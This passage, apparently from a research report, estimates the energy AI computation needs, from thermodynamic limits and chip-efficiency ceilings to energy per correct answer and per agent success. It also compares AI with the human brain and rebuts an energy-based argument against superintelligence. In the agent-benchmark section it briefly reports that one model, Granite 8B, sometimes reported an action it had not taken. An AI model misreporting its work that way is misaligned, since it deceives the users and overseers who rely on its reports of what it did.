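This bound leaves out a constant and is zero if the expression in brackets is negative. Bennett's work, which is a problem for the first paper, supplies part of the proof here. His method turns the adaptation process into a reversible one that needs one extra bit of input for every bit the original erased. Any knowledge in the system must therefore have come from the data or from those extra bits.

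Together, the two results imply that adaptation saves energy overall only if the system then answers enough questions for the total savings to exceed the energy used to adapt. If maintaining the structure uses more energy than it saves, adaptation never saves energy overall.

Perrier's example is a logic puzzle with 100 yes-or-no variables. Its solutions follow a hidden linear pattern, so only 2¹⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations are solutions. With an overhead factor of a billion, trying every combination would take 3.6 × 10¹⁸ joules, or 1,000 terawatt-hours, about twice what all the world's data centres used in 2025. A system with the pattern built in needs about 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules. A system given only five sample solutions lacks about 600 bits of the pattern, and supplying them takes at least 2 × 10⁻⁹ joules, far less than the energy saved on the first puzzle. However, trying every combination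 is about the worst method available, so the example is a poor guide to the savings over a competent solver.

The bound falls to zero once the system has received about eleven solutions, because they determine the pattern completely. The same probably applies to language models. Their information about language comes from their training data, so the formula may give a minimum of zero for training them. This is because the formula leaves out the energy needed to supply the training data and to clear it from memory afterwards.

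### Minimum costs of learning and answering

D'Ambrosia and colleagues do count the energy needed to clear the data. They study the smallest possible learning problem, fitting a straight line through the origin to a set of points, in which only the slope has to be learned. The computer reads in n points, calculates the slope, keeps it and erases the points. It therefore destroys the information in the n points minus the information in the slope.

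With ordinary 32-bit numbers, each point has about 53 bits of entropy, or slightly less if the points lie close to a line, so a million points need at least about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. This minimum grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of points. About 90% of it comes from the digits of precision in each number, so storing the data less precisely would lower the minimum nearly in proportion.

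The minimum energy needed to make a prediction with the fitted line is close to zero. The prediction is the input multiplied by the slope, so dividing by the slope recovers the input, and only rounding loses information. D'Ambrosia and colleagues expect the minimum to be significant in models with many parameters, where the output usually doesn't determine the input. They also note that a line can be fitted reversibly, so the minimum training energy in their analysis results from their decision to erase the data rather than from the problem itself.

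Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, considers a neural network that isn't digital. A neural network is a series of layers, each of which calculates its values from the layer before. In Tkachenko's version, the values are the positions of physical objects. A spring connects each position to the value that the previous layer implies, and it stretches if the two differ. When every spring is relaxed, the positions in the last layer are the network's answer.

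If the input changes slowly, the positions follow and the springs stay relaxed. Tkachenko proves that the free energy (the part of a system's energy available to do work) is the same for every input at any temperature, so moving between inputs slowly enough takes no net energy. The Landauer limit doesn't apply because it concerns memories with two or more long-lived states, and this machine has a single resting state for each input.

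The machine's minimum energy is inversely proportional to the time allowed, so halving the time doubles the energy. At the machine's fastest working speed, the minimum is about k_B T for each unit in the widest layer. A digital chip's minimum instead grows with the number of weights, because the chip performs a separate operation for each weight.

| Energy per token | Current hardware | Landauer limit for 16-bit digital | Springs, fastest useful speed | Springs, very slow |
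|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering (65 billion weights) | 1 J | 10⁻⁸ J | 10⁻¹⁴ J | 0 |
| Training (671 billion weights) | 0.1 J | 10⁻⁸ J | 10⁻¹⁴ J | 10⁻²² J |

Tkachenko offers these figures only as orders of magnitude. Training requires energy at any speed because the weights have to change, and the result has to be distinguishable from thermal noise. That takes a few k_B T per weight. At one k_B T each, 671 billion weights need about 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules for the whole training run. The last column is so small because that total is spread over 15 trillion tokens of training text.

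Tkachenko tested the theory on a simulated network with 1,510 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. When the input changed slowly, the energy came within 4% of the theoretical minimum. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing once the energy dropped below the scale of thermal noise. The simulation supports the mathematics, but it is far from a working language model. The theory omits attention, the mechanism by which language models relate words to one another, and the energy needed to hold the weights in place after training. Each physical machine of this kind would also need its own training, whereas a trained digital model can be copied with almost no effort.

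The minimum energy for training grows with the number of weights in Tkachenko's analysis, with the amount of data in D'Ambrosia and colleagues' analysis, and with how much the data leave out in Perrier's. The results differ because each analysis includes different erasures. Tkachenko's result is also evidence against the assumption in Perrier's first paper, because the spring network could reach a full score while destroying almost no information.

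### How far current chips are from the limit

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates that a model with 120 billion weights uses 0.374 joules per output token on a modern AI chip. A language model performs about two FLOP per weight for each token, which is 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for this model. Each FLOP therefore uses 1.6 × 10⁻¹² joules, about 540 million times the Landauer limit. Takahashi and Hayashi assume a less efficient system that performs 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, which gives a ratio of 1.4 billion.

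Both ratios are based on the arbitrary assumption that each FLOP erases one bit. The table divides the same 0.374 joules by the Landauer limit for different counts of erased bits.

| What counts as erased | Bits per token | Minimum energy | Actual ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bits per FLOP, as a rough guess at what the gates discard | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ J | 5 × 10⁴ |
| 16 bits per FLOP | 3.8 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ J | 3 × 10⁷ |
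| 1 bit per FLOP | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ J | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Only the output, at 12 bits per token | 12 | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10¹⁹ |

The chip and its work are the same in every row, yet the gap varies by more than fourteen orders of magnitude. Demaine and colleagues had the same problem with an Intel server processor. If each of its 4.3 billion transistors discards a bit in every computation, the processor is 67 million times closer to the limit than if it only overwrites one 64-bit number. They suspect that the actual figure is somewhere between the two.

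The largest published gaps between AI's energy use and the thermodynamic limit come from counting only the output. In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) start from 1.8 joules and 12 bits of output per token, and conclude that AI hardware is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times less efficient than the limit. They attribute this gap to logic gates that use about 10³ to 10⁶ times the Landauer limit each time they switch, and to the around 10¹² FLOP needed for one token, each involving many gates. Most of the gap therefore comes from the amount of computation each token requires.

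Counting gate operations shows how much more efficient a conventional chip could become while doing the same calculations in the same irreversible way. Counting output bits assumes that a machine could do all the intermediate work without dissipating any energy, which Bennett's method allows in principle if the machine runs extremely slowly and has enough memory. Litowitz and colleagues correctly infer from their figure that enormous efficiency gains are thermodynamically possible, but almost all of those gains would require reversible machines or far less computation per token, rather than better versions of today's chips. In Tkachenko's slow limit, the minimum energy is zero, which makes the ratio of actual to minimum energy infinite, so a ratio of this kind reveals little about what engineers can build.

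The Landauer limit won't constrain the growth of AI in the next decade, even if power does. At 16 bits per FLOP, which gives one of the smaller gaps, the chip still uses about 34 million times the minimum energy. Applied to the 155 terawatt-hours that AI-focused data centres used in 2025, that ratio gives a minimum of under 5 megawatt-hours, less than a typical American home uses in a year.

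## How far chips could still improve, and the comparison with the brain

Conventional chips will stop improving long before they reach the Landauer limit, because of how they store and move bits.

Nearly all AI chips use CMOS, a technology in which electrical switches called transistors do the logic. A chip changes a bit by charging or discharging a transistor and the wire attached to it, and most of the energy turns into heat. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives rough energy figures for the chips of that time. A picojoule (pJ) is 10⁻¹² joules.

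| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.0001–0.1 pJ |
| One 16-bit FLOP | 0.15 pJ |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 0.6 pJ |
| Fetching one bit from main memory | 5 pJ |

Fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of the arithmetic, so a chip saves energy by using each number many times before fetching another. Handling more requests at once lowers the energy per token partly because the requests share the weights that the chip has fetched.

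Even a perfectly made switch would need more energy than the Landauer limit, because thermal noise would keep flipping a bit held by so little energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times the limit. A single multiplication also involves hundreds of transistors.

Charging a chip's wires also takes energy, in proportion to their capacitance (how much charge they take up per volt) and to the square of the voltage. Wire capacitance has stayed near 2 picofarads per centimetre for about 15 years, and smaller transistors help only by making the wires shorter. Lowering the voltage helps more, but at very low voltages a transistor behaves much the same whether it is on or off. At the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, it carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved.

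### The ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum possible efficiency of a CMOS chip for four-bit arithmetic, which is imprecise but often good enough for AI. They made separate estimates for transistors and wires.

For transistors, they multiplied the energy per switch by the number of switches per operation. A simple four-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors. Typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at once, which gives a low estimate of 30 switches per operation, but control circuits could raise the number to 3,000. For wires, they assumed that every switch charges one wire, and calculated its length from how small transistors might become.

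| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance of wire | 0.2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

With each input at the geometric middle of its range, transistors alone would allow 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule, and wires alone would allow almost the same. (For wires, the best case works out at 1.3 × 10¹⁹. Ho and colleagues print 1.3 × 10¹⁸, apparently a slip, since they use 10¹⁹ later on.)

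A real chip uses energy in both ways, so they added the two amounts. They drew the inputs at random from these ranges. Their central estimate of the ceiling was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the true ceiling could easily be five times higher or lower. At the central estimate, each operation would still use about 74,000 times the Landauer limit.

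Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, performed about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes roughly 16 times as much circuitry as multiplying four-bit ones, so the equivalent ceiling for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency.

This ceiling is optimistic because it includes only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. At 5 picojoules per bit, fetching one four-bit number from memory would take as much energy as 94,000 operations at the ceiling. Unless memory also improves, or chips reuse each number far more often, efficiency will level off much sooner.

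The ceiling also limits how cheap computation can get. In 2023 the electricity to run an H100 for five years cost about a tenth as much as the chip, but if chips became almost free, electricity would be the main cost. At the ceiling, 10²⁶ four-bit operations, as many as in a recent leading training run, would take only about 6 megawatt-hours, or $600 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. This excludes the energy for memory and everything else outside the arithmetic.

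### Where chips stood in 2026

Nvidia's Rubin chip, which the company says is in full production, performs 35 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations a second. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports two standard power settings for it, 1,800 and 2,300 watts. Microsoft's *Maia 200* reports that the company's own chip performs just over 10 × 10¹⁵ operations a second within 750 watts. Heise online's *Microsoft Azure* lists Google's TPU v7 at 2.3 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second and an estimated 1,000 watts.

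The table compares these chips with the central estimate of the ceiling, assuming Rubin runs at full speed on either setting. The last column assumes efficiency improves by 40% a year.

| Chip | Format | Operations per joule | Factor left | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, as of 2023 | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207 | 16 |
| TPU v7 | 16-bit | 2.3 × 10¹² | 130 | 14 |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 130–170 | 15 |
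| Rubin | 4-bit | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ | 240–310 | 16–17 |
| Maia 200 | 4-bit | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 350 | 17 |

The 40% annual improvement comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gave roughly the same rate in 2026. At that pace, chips would reach the central estimate of the ceiling between about 2040 and 2043. A ceiling five times higher or lower would move the date by about five years.

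The four-bit gap in 2026 is wider than the 207-fold gap for the H100, although chips have improved. Ho and colleagues assumed that going from 16 bits to four cuts the energy needed for arithmetic by a factor of 16, but Rubin does only about nine times as many four-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. At 16 bits, Rubin is 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100. At 40% a year, that improvement would take roughly one year, but the chips are nearly four years apart.

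Part of the reason is that Nvidia expects most AI work to move to narrower formats, so it doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units only for four- and eight-bit numbers. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes another of its methods, which is to skip calculations with values near zero. But designers who have already gone from 16 bits to four can't repeat that step many more times. Future gains will have to come more from transistors, wires and memory, so 14 to 17 years is more likely too short than too long.

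Useful work per joule can keep rising after operations per joule stop improving. Rubin does only about twice as many four-bit operations per joule as its predecessor, yet Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt. The tenfold figure is the vendor's best case, but faster memory and better connections between chips do increase the useful work done per joule. A better model may also need fewer operations for the same answer.

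### Reversible, neuromorphic and thermodynamic hardware

Ho and colleagues' ceiling applies to digital chips that lose the energy of every switch as heat and keep memory separate from logic. Other designs could in principle exceed it.

Reversible circuits recover most of the energy by charging and discharging slowly. Ho and colleagues consider this possible but very hard in digital CMOS, because designers would have to rework the circuits so that signals arrive at the same time. None of the 2026 chips in the table works this way.

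Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons. Their units typically stay inactive until they have a signal to send, and the chips store data close to where they use it, which avoids much of the energy use of memory access. Intel and IBM have built such chips, but what they can do well is still an open question. Chirimuuta's *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* asks how brain-like the hardware must be to match the brain's combination of robustness, adaptability and efficiency. Chirimuuta argues that if this combination depends on living cells, neuromorphic engineers will have to turn to synthetic biology.

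Thermodynamic computers use thermal noise, which ordinary chips spend energy to suppress. Their parts fluctuate at random, and the designer sets the forces between them so that they move towards states that represent an answer. In *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, Whitelam (2025) trained a small digital neural network to recognise handwritten digits, then simulated a thermodynamic computer on an ordinary one and adjusted it until its 74 moving parts ended up in states similar to the network's. The network recognised 97.3% of the test digits and the simulated machine 92.0%, so the machine made about three times as many errors.

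The digital network performs 26,432 multiply-and-add steps per digit. At 1 picojoule each, these use about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ joules in total. Whitelam estimates that a physical version of the machine would need about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, including its heat and an allowance for the inputs and connections. The projected energy advantage is therefore a factor of more than 10⁷.

Nobody has built that machine, and the estimate leaves out the electronics that would read the answer. One picojoule per step is also high by 2026 standards, since Rubin needs about 0.13 picojoules for a four-bit multiply-and-add. The projected advantage over a conventional chip at Ho and colleagues' ceiling would be about 27,000-fold. If the digital network were allowed as many errors as that machine, it could be smaller, and the advantage would shrink further.

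Some thermodynamic chips already exist. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) describes X0, a small working chip that the company has put into dozens of desktop machines for early users. Its successor, Z1, has 269,568 "pbits", circuits that produce a random 0 or 1 with adjustable odds. By summer 2026 Extropic had finished designing Z1 for manufacture, and it plans to offer early access in 2027. In July, Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent for up to $75 million from the US government. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) presents a chip from another company, Normal Computing.

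Extropic projects up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of ordinary AI chips "for the right workloads". Z1's specifications give some idea of what that would require. If all its pbits update 50 million times a second on 1 watt, each update takes about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. That is about as much energy as one four-bit operation on Rubin, and nearly 200 times Whitelam's estimate for recognising an entire digit. The real figure may be lower, because Extropic gives Z1's power as under 1 watt.

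An update combines signals from 16 neighbours and draws a random result, so it does more work than a single operation. This makes a large advantage plausible for programs that need a lot of random sampling. Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers instead, and Extropic's *Z1T* explores how to run similar models on Z1 and ordinary chips together.

### An hour of human work

People usually cite the human brain as evidence that much more efficient computing is possible. It runs on about 20 watts. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* contrasts this with the world's largest supercomputer, which draws more than a million times as much power. But comparing power alone leaves out how much work each system does.

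The Quantum Record compares the brain's 20 joules per second with the thousands of joules used for one AI answer, and concludes that the brain needs thousands of times less energy for a reasoned decision. By the article's figures, a 10,000-token answer takes 3,850 to 6,840 joules. The brain uses that much in three to six minutes, so it uses less energy than the AI only if the person can produce the answer faster than that.

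For a task that takes a person an hour, the brain uses 20 watt-hours, or 72,000 joules. Suppose a model can do the same task in one long answer, using the 2,200 joules that Qwen 3 32B averaged on hard problems. Even if the rest of the server and the building double that figure, the model uses about a sixteenth of the brain's energy. If the task instead needs an agent that uses 150 watt-hours, the agent uses 7.5 times the brain's energy. If that agent succeeds only one time in three, it uses 450 watt-hours per success, more than 20 times the brain's energy, assuming the person always succeeds.

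The human figure also depends on the accounting boundary. A brain needs a body and keeps running outside working hours.

| What counts as the person's energy | Energy per hour of work |
|---|---|
| The brain, during that hour | 20 Wh |
| The brain all day, for eight hours of work | 60 Wh |
| The whole body all day, at 2,000 kilocalories | 290 Wh |

With the widest boundary, an agent that uses 150 watt-hours and succeeds needs about half as much energy as the person. But people eat whether or not they work, so giving the job to an agent doesn't save the person's 290 watt-hours. The first row is better for comparing brains with chips as computing devices, but none of the three rows gives a ratio that holds for all tasks.

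Training further complicates the comparison. A growing brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years, and training Grok 4 took 88,000 times as much energy. But a company can run many copies of a trained model, so the energy spent on training can support more work than one person could do.

Researchers also disagree about how close the brain is to its physical limit, and as with chips, the result depends almost entirely on what counts as an erased bit. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the brain at 79% of the maximum possible efficiency, assuming that each new stretch of a neuron's electrical signal erases the previous one. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, assumed that a neuron loses about one bit each time it fires, and found the brain to be about 11 orders of magnitude from the limit.

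### Stiefel and Coggan's argument against superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, use the brain's efficiency to argue that an AI far more capable than people is very unlikely on current types of hardware, because it would need more power than any country has. Their formula is

power needed = E × f × G × s

E is the power of one brain, which they put at 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. G is the number of brains the AI has to match, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

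Stiefel and Coggan's estimate depends almost entirely on f, which they base on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. The project's supercomputer drew about 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons, which scales up to 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain. The computer also took more than eight hours to simulate each second of brain activity, so they multiply by another 30,000. They put f at 2.7 × 10¹³, although their inputs give only about a quarter of that.

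The formula gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts for an AI that surpasses all eight billion people, or about 2% of the Sun's total output. It gives 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts for one that surpasses a single person, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Correcting f would lower both results fourfold, but they would still be about 0.5% of the Sun's output and 200 times U.S. capacity.

However, f measures the energy needed to imitate a brain's cells, whereas an AI only has to do what the brain does. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer a few microseconds. At 20 watts, the person's brain uses 72,000 joules. A 150-watt laptop that finishes in ten microseconds uses 0.0015 joules, so it is about 50 million times more efficient at this task.

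Sandberg was replying to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had made an earlier version of the argument and estimated that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg objected that assuming some number of operations for the brain and then calculating their energy "will give you any answer you want". The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP per second for simulating a human brain, depending on the level of detail. At the 16-bit efficiency that Nvidia gives for an entire Rubin data centre, the low end needs about 600 watts and the high end 6 × 10¹⁷ watts. The estimate also depends heavily on how each neuron is modelled. One detailed model takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, while a simpler one takes 13 and may behave similarly enough.

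Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this objection. They agree that an AI needn't copy the brain's biology, but they say it must do the same amount of computation, and they don't accept "shortcuts" through clever programming. Success at chess, mazes or writing therefore doesn't count as evidence against their view. Their conclusion is close to true by definition, because any ability a program achieves with little computation counts as a shortcut. People who want a task done have no reason to care whether the program used a shortcut.

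They also allow that leaving out biological detail might cut the power needed by a factor of 1,000, which they say would reduce the problem but not solve it. An AI that surpasses one person would then need 9.7 × 10¹¹ watts, slightly below the US generating capacity they cite. The argument for impossibility then depends on the AI having to match all eight billion human brains, even though much of their activity goes into seeing, moving and working out things that other people already know.

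A reply to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a forum post about the brain's efficiency, argues that an AI could be the size of a factory. One gigawatt would power 50 million human brains, so a data centre using that much power could be a million times less efficient than a brain and still have enough power to do the thinking of 50 people.

Stiefel and Coggan give good reason to think that today's chips can't simulate a whole human brain in molecular detail at full speed. Their argument is much weaker against AI that works in other ways. As Sandberg notes, the brain proves that a system can think on as little energy as the brain uses, but other systems might need far less for the same mental task.

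## Laboratory measurements of energy per correct answer and per finished task

To measure energy per correct answer, researchers have to run the model on a machine they can meter and then check its answers. This mostly limits them to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 took this approach, two with models answering single questions and two with agents given whole tasks.

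### Small models on personal computers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues applied their accuracy-per-watt measure to about a million questions: 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning problems and 38,500 exam questions. More than 20 small models answered them on eight types of chip, one question at a time, while software sampled the chip's power every 50 milliseconds. A model counted as small if it used at most 20 billion weights for each token. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, qualified because it uses only a few billion of its roughly 120 billion weights for each token.

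To track progress, the researchers paired each year's best small model with a leading chip for personal computers and workstations. The last column shows average power, which is accuracy divided by accuracy per watt.

| Year | Model | Chip | Accuracy | Points per watt | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.180 | 271 W |
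| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, and a later version of the paper reports the same figure. The factor of 3.1 for models is the rise in accuracy, and the factor of 1.7 for chips is the fall in power. This split attributes all of the accuracy gain to models and all of the power reduction to chips, although a model's design also affects how much power a chip draws.

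Part of the fall in power may also come from where the researchers measured it. On the Apple computer they measured the power of the graphics processor (GPU) alone, whereas the sensors on Nvidia's cards include the card's memory. Yang and Armour tested a different desktop computer whose processors share one memory, and found that the whole chip package used 1.69 times as much energy as its GPU. A gap of that size on the Apple machine would cancel almost all of the 1.7-fold gain from chips. It wouldn't affect the threefold gain in accuracy, which is the more secure result.

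Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that small models can handle 88.7% of the questions, counting every question that at least one of the models got right. To match that figure, a user would need to know in advance which model to ask. The best single model managed about 71%. Luck also contributes to the higher figure, because one of the exams offers ten options per question, and if 20 programs guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time.

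The researchers then simulated a day with 80.2 million questions. A router, a program that picks a model for each question, sent easy questions to four small models on Apple computers and hard ones to Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, on a data-centre chip that handled 16 questions at once. A perfect router would send 80.7% of the questions to the small models and use 80.4% less energy than using the large model for every question. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time would save 64%, and one that did so 60% of the time would save 48%.

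The simulation probably overestimates these savings. It sends every misrouted question to the large model, so a mistake wastes energy but never produces a wrong answer. A real router would also send some hard questions to models that can't answer them.

The 80.4% energy saving reported for a perfect router is also surprisingly high. If easy and hard questions take about the same energy on the large model, a small model must use less than half a percent of that energy to achieve this saving. But the large model uses only about six times as many weights per token as the small model that uses the fewest, and the same study found Apple's chip less efficient than data-centre chips. If a small model needed a quarter of the large one's energy, a perfect router would still save about 60%.

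### Similar scores, very different energy

Yang and Armour tested 86 open-weight models released between July 2024 and August 2026, with 0.8 billion to 400 billion weights. Seven benchmarks covered following instructions, general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and tool use. The hardware ranged from a gaming graphics card to a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Many models ran both with and without reasoning, which brought the total to 134 set-ups.

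Unlike Saad-Falcon and colleagues, they kept each machine fully loaded by sending more requests than it could accept, so some were always waiting. They excluded the first 10% and last 15% of each run, when the machine was filling up or emptying. The energy figures therefore apply to a busy service.

Of the 82 set-ups in the main comparison, 61 were off the efficiency frontier. For a typical set-up off the frontier, another scored at least as well while using between a fifth and two fifths of the energy. In the worst case, the alternative used 1/27 of the energy. Measurement noise explains little of this. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the scores and varied the energy readings, 18 of the 21 set-ups on the frontier stayed there in at least 85% of the trials.

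The differences were just as large among models that were good at mathematics. On AIME, a US competition for school students, 29 set-ups answered at least 80% of the problems correctly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with medium reasoning effort on a single workstation card, needed 1.5 watt-hours per correct answer. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, needed 50 watt-hours with reasoning on, 33 times as much. The range was wider still among weaker models, with a highest figure of 815 watt-hours, because the total energy used by a model that is almost always wrong is divided by very few correct answers.

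Part of the 33-fold gap comes from hardware, since GLM-4.7 needed the eight-chip server. When Yang and Armour ran one group of models on four smaller machines, the least efficient machine used about four times as much GPU energy as the most efficient one. The models ranked in almost the same order on all four, so a buyer can use tests from someone else's machine to learn which model is more efficient, but not to learn how many watt-hours it will use on their own.

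Newer models weren't clearly more efficient. Among set-ups without reasoning, scores rose by 22–29% for each year of release date, but energy per point of score showed no detectable trend. The best result improved by a factor of 5 to 32 over the oldest models tested, depending on the machine. These findings are compatible with the 5.3-fold gain in accuracy per watt that Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported, because they picked the best model of each year, while Yang and Armour included many ordinary ones. Yang and Armour also tested few models from before mid-2025, so their comparison is a weak test of long-term progress.

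### Reasoning, output limits and token counts

Reasoning mode was one of the largest influences on energy use. The 23-fold difference that Chung and colleagues found, described earlier, was between ordinary conversation and hard problems. Yang and Armour isolated the effect of reasoning by giving 44 models and model versions the same questions with reasoning off and then on. Reasoning multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average and raised the overall score by a median of 4.5 points, though eight of the 44 scored lower with it on.

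The benefit depended heavily on who made the model. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7. In each of the three machine classes, a reasoning set-up scored highest, but a set-up without reasoning came within five points of it using a sixth to a quarter of the energy.

Some of the poor results came from limits on response length. Each benchmark capped responses at between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, and a model that reached the cap before answering was marked wrong. Models hit the cap on 17% of questions with reasoning on, compared with 3% with reasoning off. The four Qwen set-ups that lost most hit it on 25–62% of questions, using energy on long chains of reasoning that earned no credit.

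Yang and Armour reran four reasoning set-ups with caps of up to 128,000 tokens. Compared with the 32,000-token cap, scores on the 2026 AIME problems rose by 7 to 25 points, while energy use rose by a factor of 1.1 to 6.1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash moved from last of the four to first. In the final doubling of the cap, one model used 1 watt-hour for each extra point and another used 239. A ranking of reasoning models is therefore valid only for the cap used in the test.

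In the longer runs, energy per token also rose as responses filled the chips' memory, with the last tokens taking 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the early ones. The number of responses a machine could process together fell to 19–37% of its starting level, yet power stayed at 78–94%.

Counting tokens is a poor substitute for measuring energy, partly because models differ in size and design. Across all the set-ups, energy per token varied three- to tenfold on the same machine and had almost no relation to how many tokens a model wrote. Google's Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B wrote nearly the same number of tokens but differed 23-fold in energy. Token counts put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but a frontier drawn with tokens instead of energy kept only 10 of 25 members.

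### Agents and failed attempts

Unlike a model answering a single question, an agent may call its model many times, give up and start again. *Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy an agent running Mistral 7B used on a logic question that it solved on its third attempt. The three attempts used 160, 167 and 159 joules, which add up to 487 joules before rounding, over 21 calls to the model.

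The average call used about 23 joules, a figure that gives no hint of the two failures. Counting only the attempt that worked gives 159 joules, a third of the true amount. Panigrahy and colleagues therefore charge every attempt to the goal it served and define

energy per successful goal (EpSG) = energy of all attempts at all goals ÷ number of goals achieved correctly

This equals the average energy per goal divided by the success rate. If an agent never succeeds, the measure is undefined.

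The researchers forced some attempts to time out to measure how much energy retries add. On reasoning questions, each failed attempt added about as much energy as a goal that succeeded on the first attempt. Two forced failures raised the energy per goal by a factor of 2.6 to 2.9, while the energy per call changed by no more than 15%.

A model can also finish a task without doing it correctly. The researchers gave four models the same 30 conversations from a public benchmark for agents, which requires them to use software tools over several turns. They ran some models through the set many more times than others.

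| Model | Finished | Correct | Energy per goal | EpSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 96% | 86% | 983 J | 1,145 J |
| Granite 8B | 100% | 0% | 1,860 J | undefined |
| gpt-oss 20B | 96% | 78% | 2,223 J | 2,834 J |
| Mistral Small 24B | 100% | 76% | 3,458 J | 4,546 J |

Granite got nothing right, even though it ranks second-best by energy per goal. In the cases the researchers checked by hand, it either wrote its tool commands as ordinary text or reported an action it had not taken.

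In a separate test, the researchers ranked models on seven types of question, each with and without an agent, which gave 14 rankings. Using EpSG instead of energy per goal changed which model ranked first in six of them. Each time, TinyLlama, a model with one billion weights, used the least energy per goal, but Qwen3 30B was correct so much more often that it used less energy per success. Five of the six changes held even when the researchers assumed the highest success rate that the data reasonably allowed for TinyLlama and the lowest for Qwen3.

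### When an agent is worth the energy

The same measure can show whether a task needs an agent at all. Panigrahy and colleagues divide the agent's EpSG by the EpSG of a single call to the same model, which gets the question once and has no tools. They call the result the Orchestration Overhead Index. Below 1, the agent uses less energy per success. It is the product of two ratios:

index = (agent's energy per goal ÷ single call's energy per goal) × (single call's success rate ÷ agent's success rate)

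The break-even rule follows directly. The agent has the lower EpSG only if

agent's success rate > energy ratio × single call's success rate

Because no success rate can exceed 100%, an agent that uses ten times as much energy per attempt as a single call can use less energy per finished task only on tasks where the single call succeeds less than 10% of the time.

With Qwen3 30B, a single call solved 48 of 50 school mathematics problems and the agent solved 45. The index was 4.8, which implies that the agent used 4.5 times as much energy per problem. At that ratio, an agent that solved all 50 problems would have matched the single call's energy per correct answer only if the single call had solved about 11. On one problem the researchers followed in detail, a single call used 142 joules. The agent wrote a plan, solved the problem twice and then composed a final answer, using 853 joules to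 reach the same result.

The researchers made 45 comparisons between an agent and a single model call. In 41, the agent needed 1.84 to 51 times as much energy per success as the single call, and in 40 of those it would have needed more even if it had solved every task. The other four comparisons used an exact calculation that the models could rarely do without a tool. A single call got at most 10% of these right, while the agent used a calculator and needed at most 0.17 times as much energy per success.

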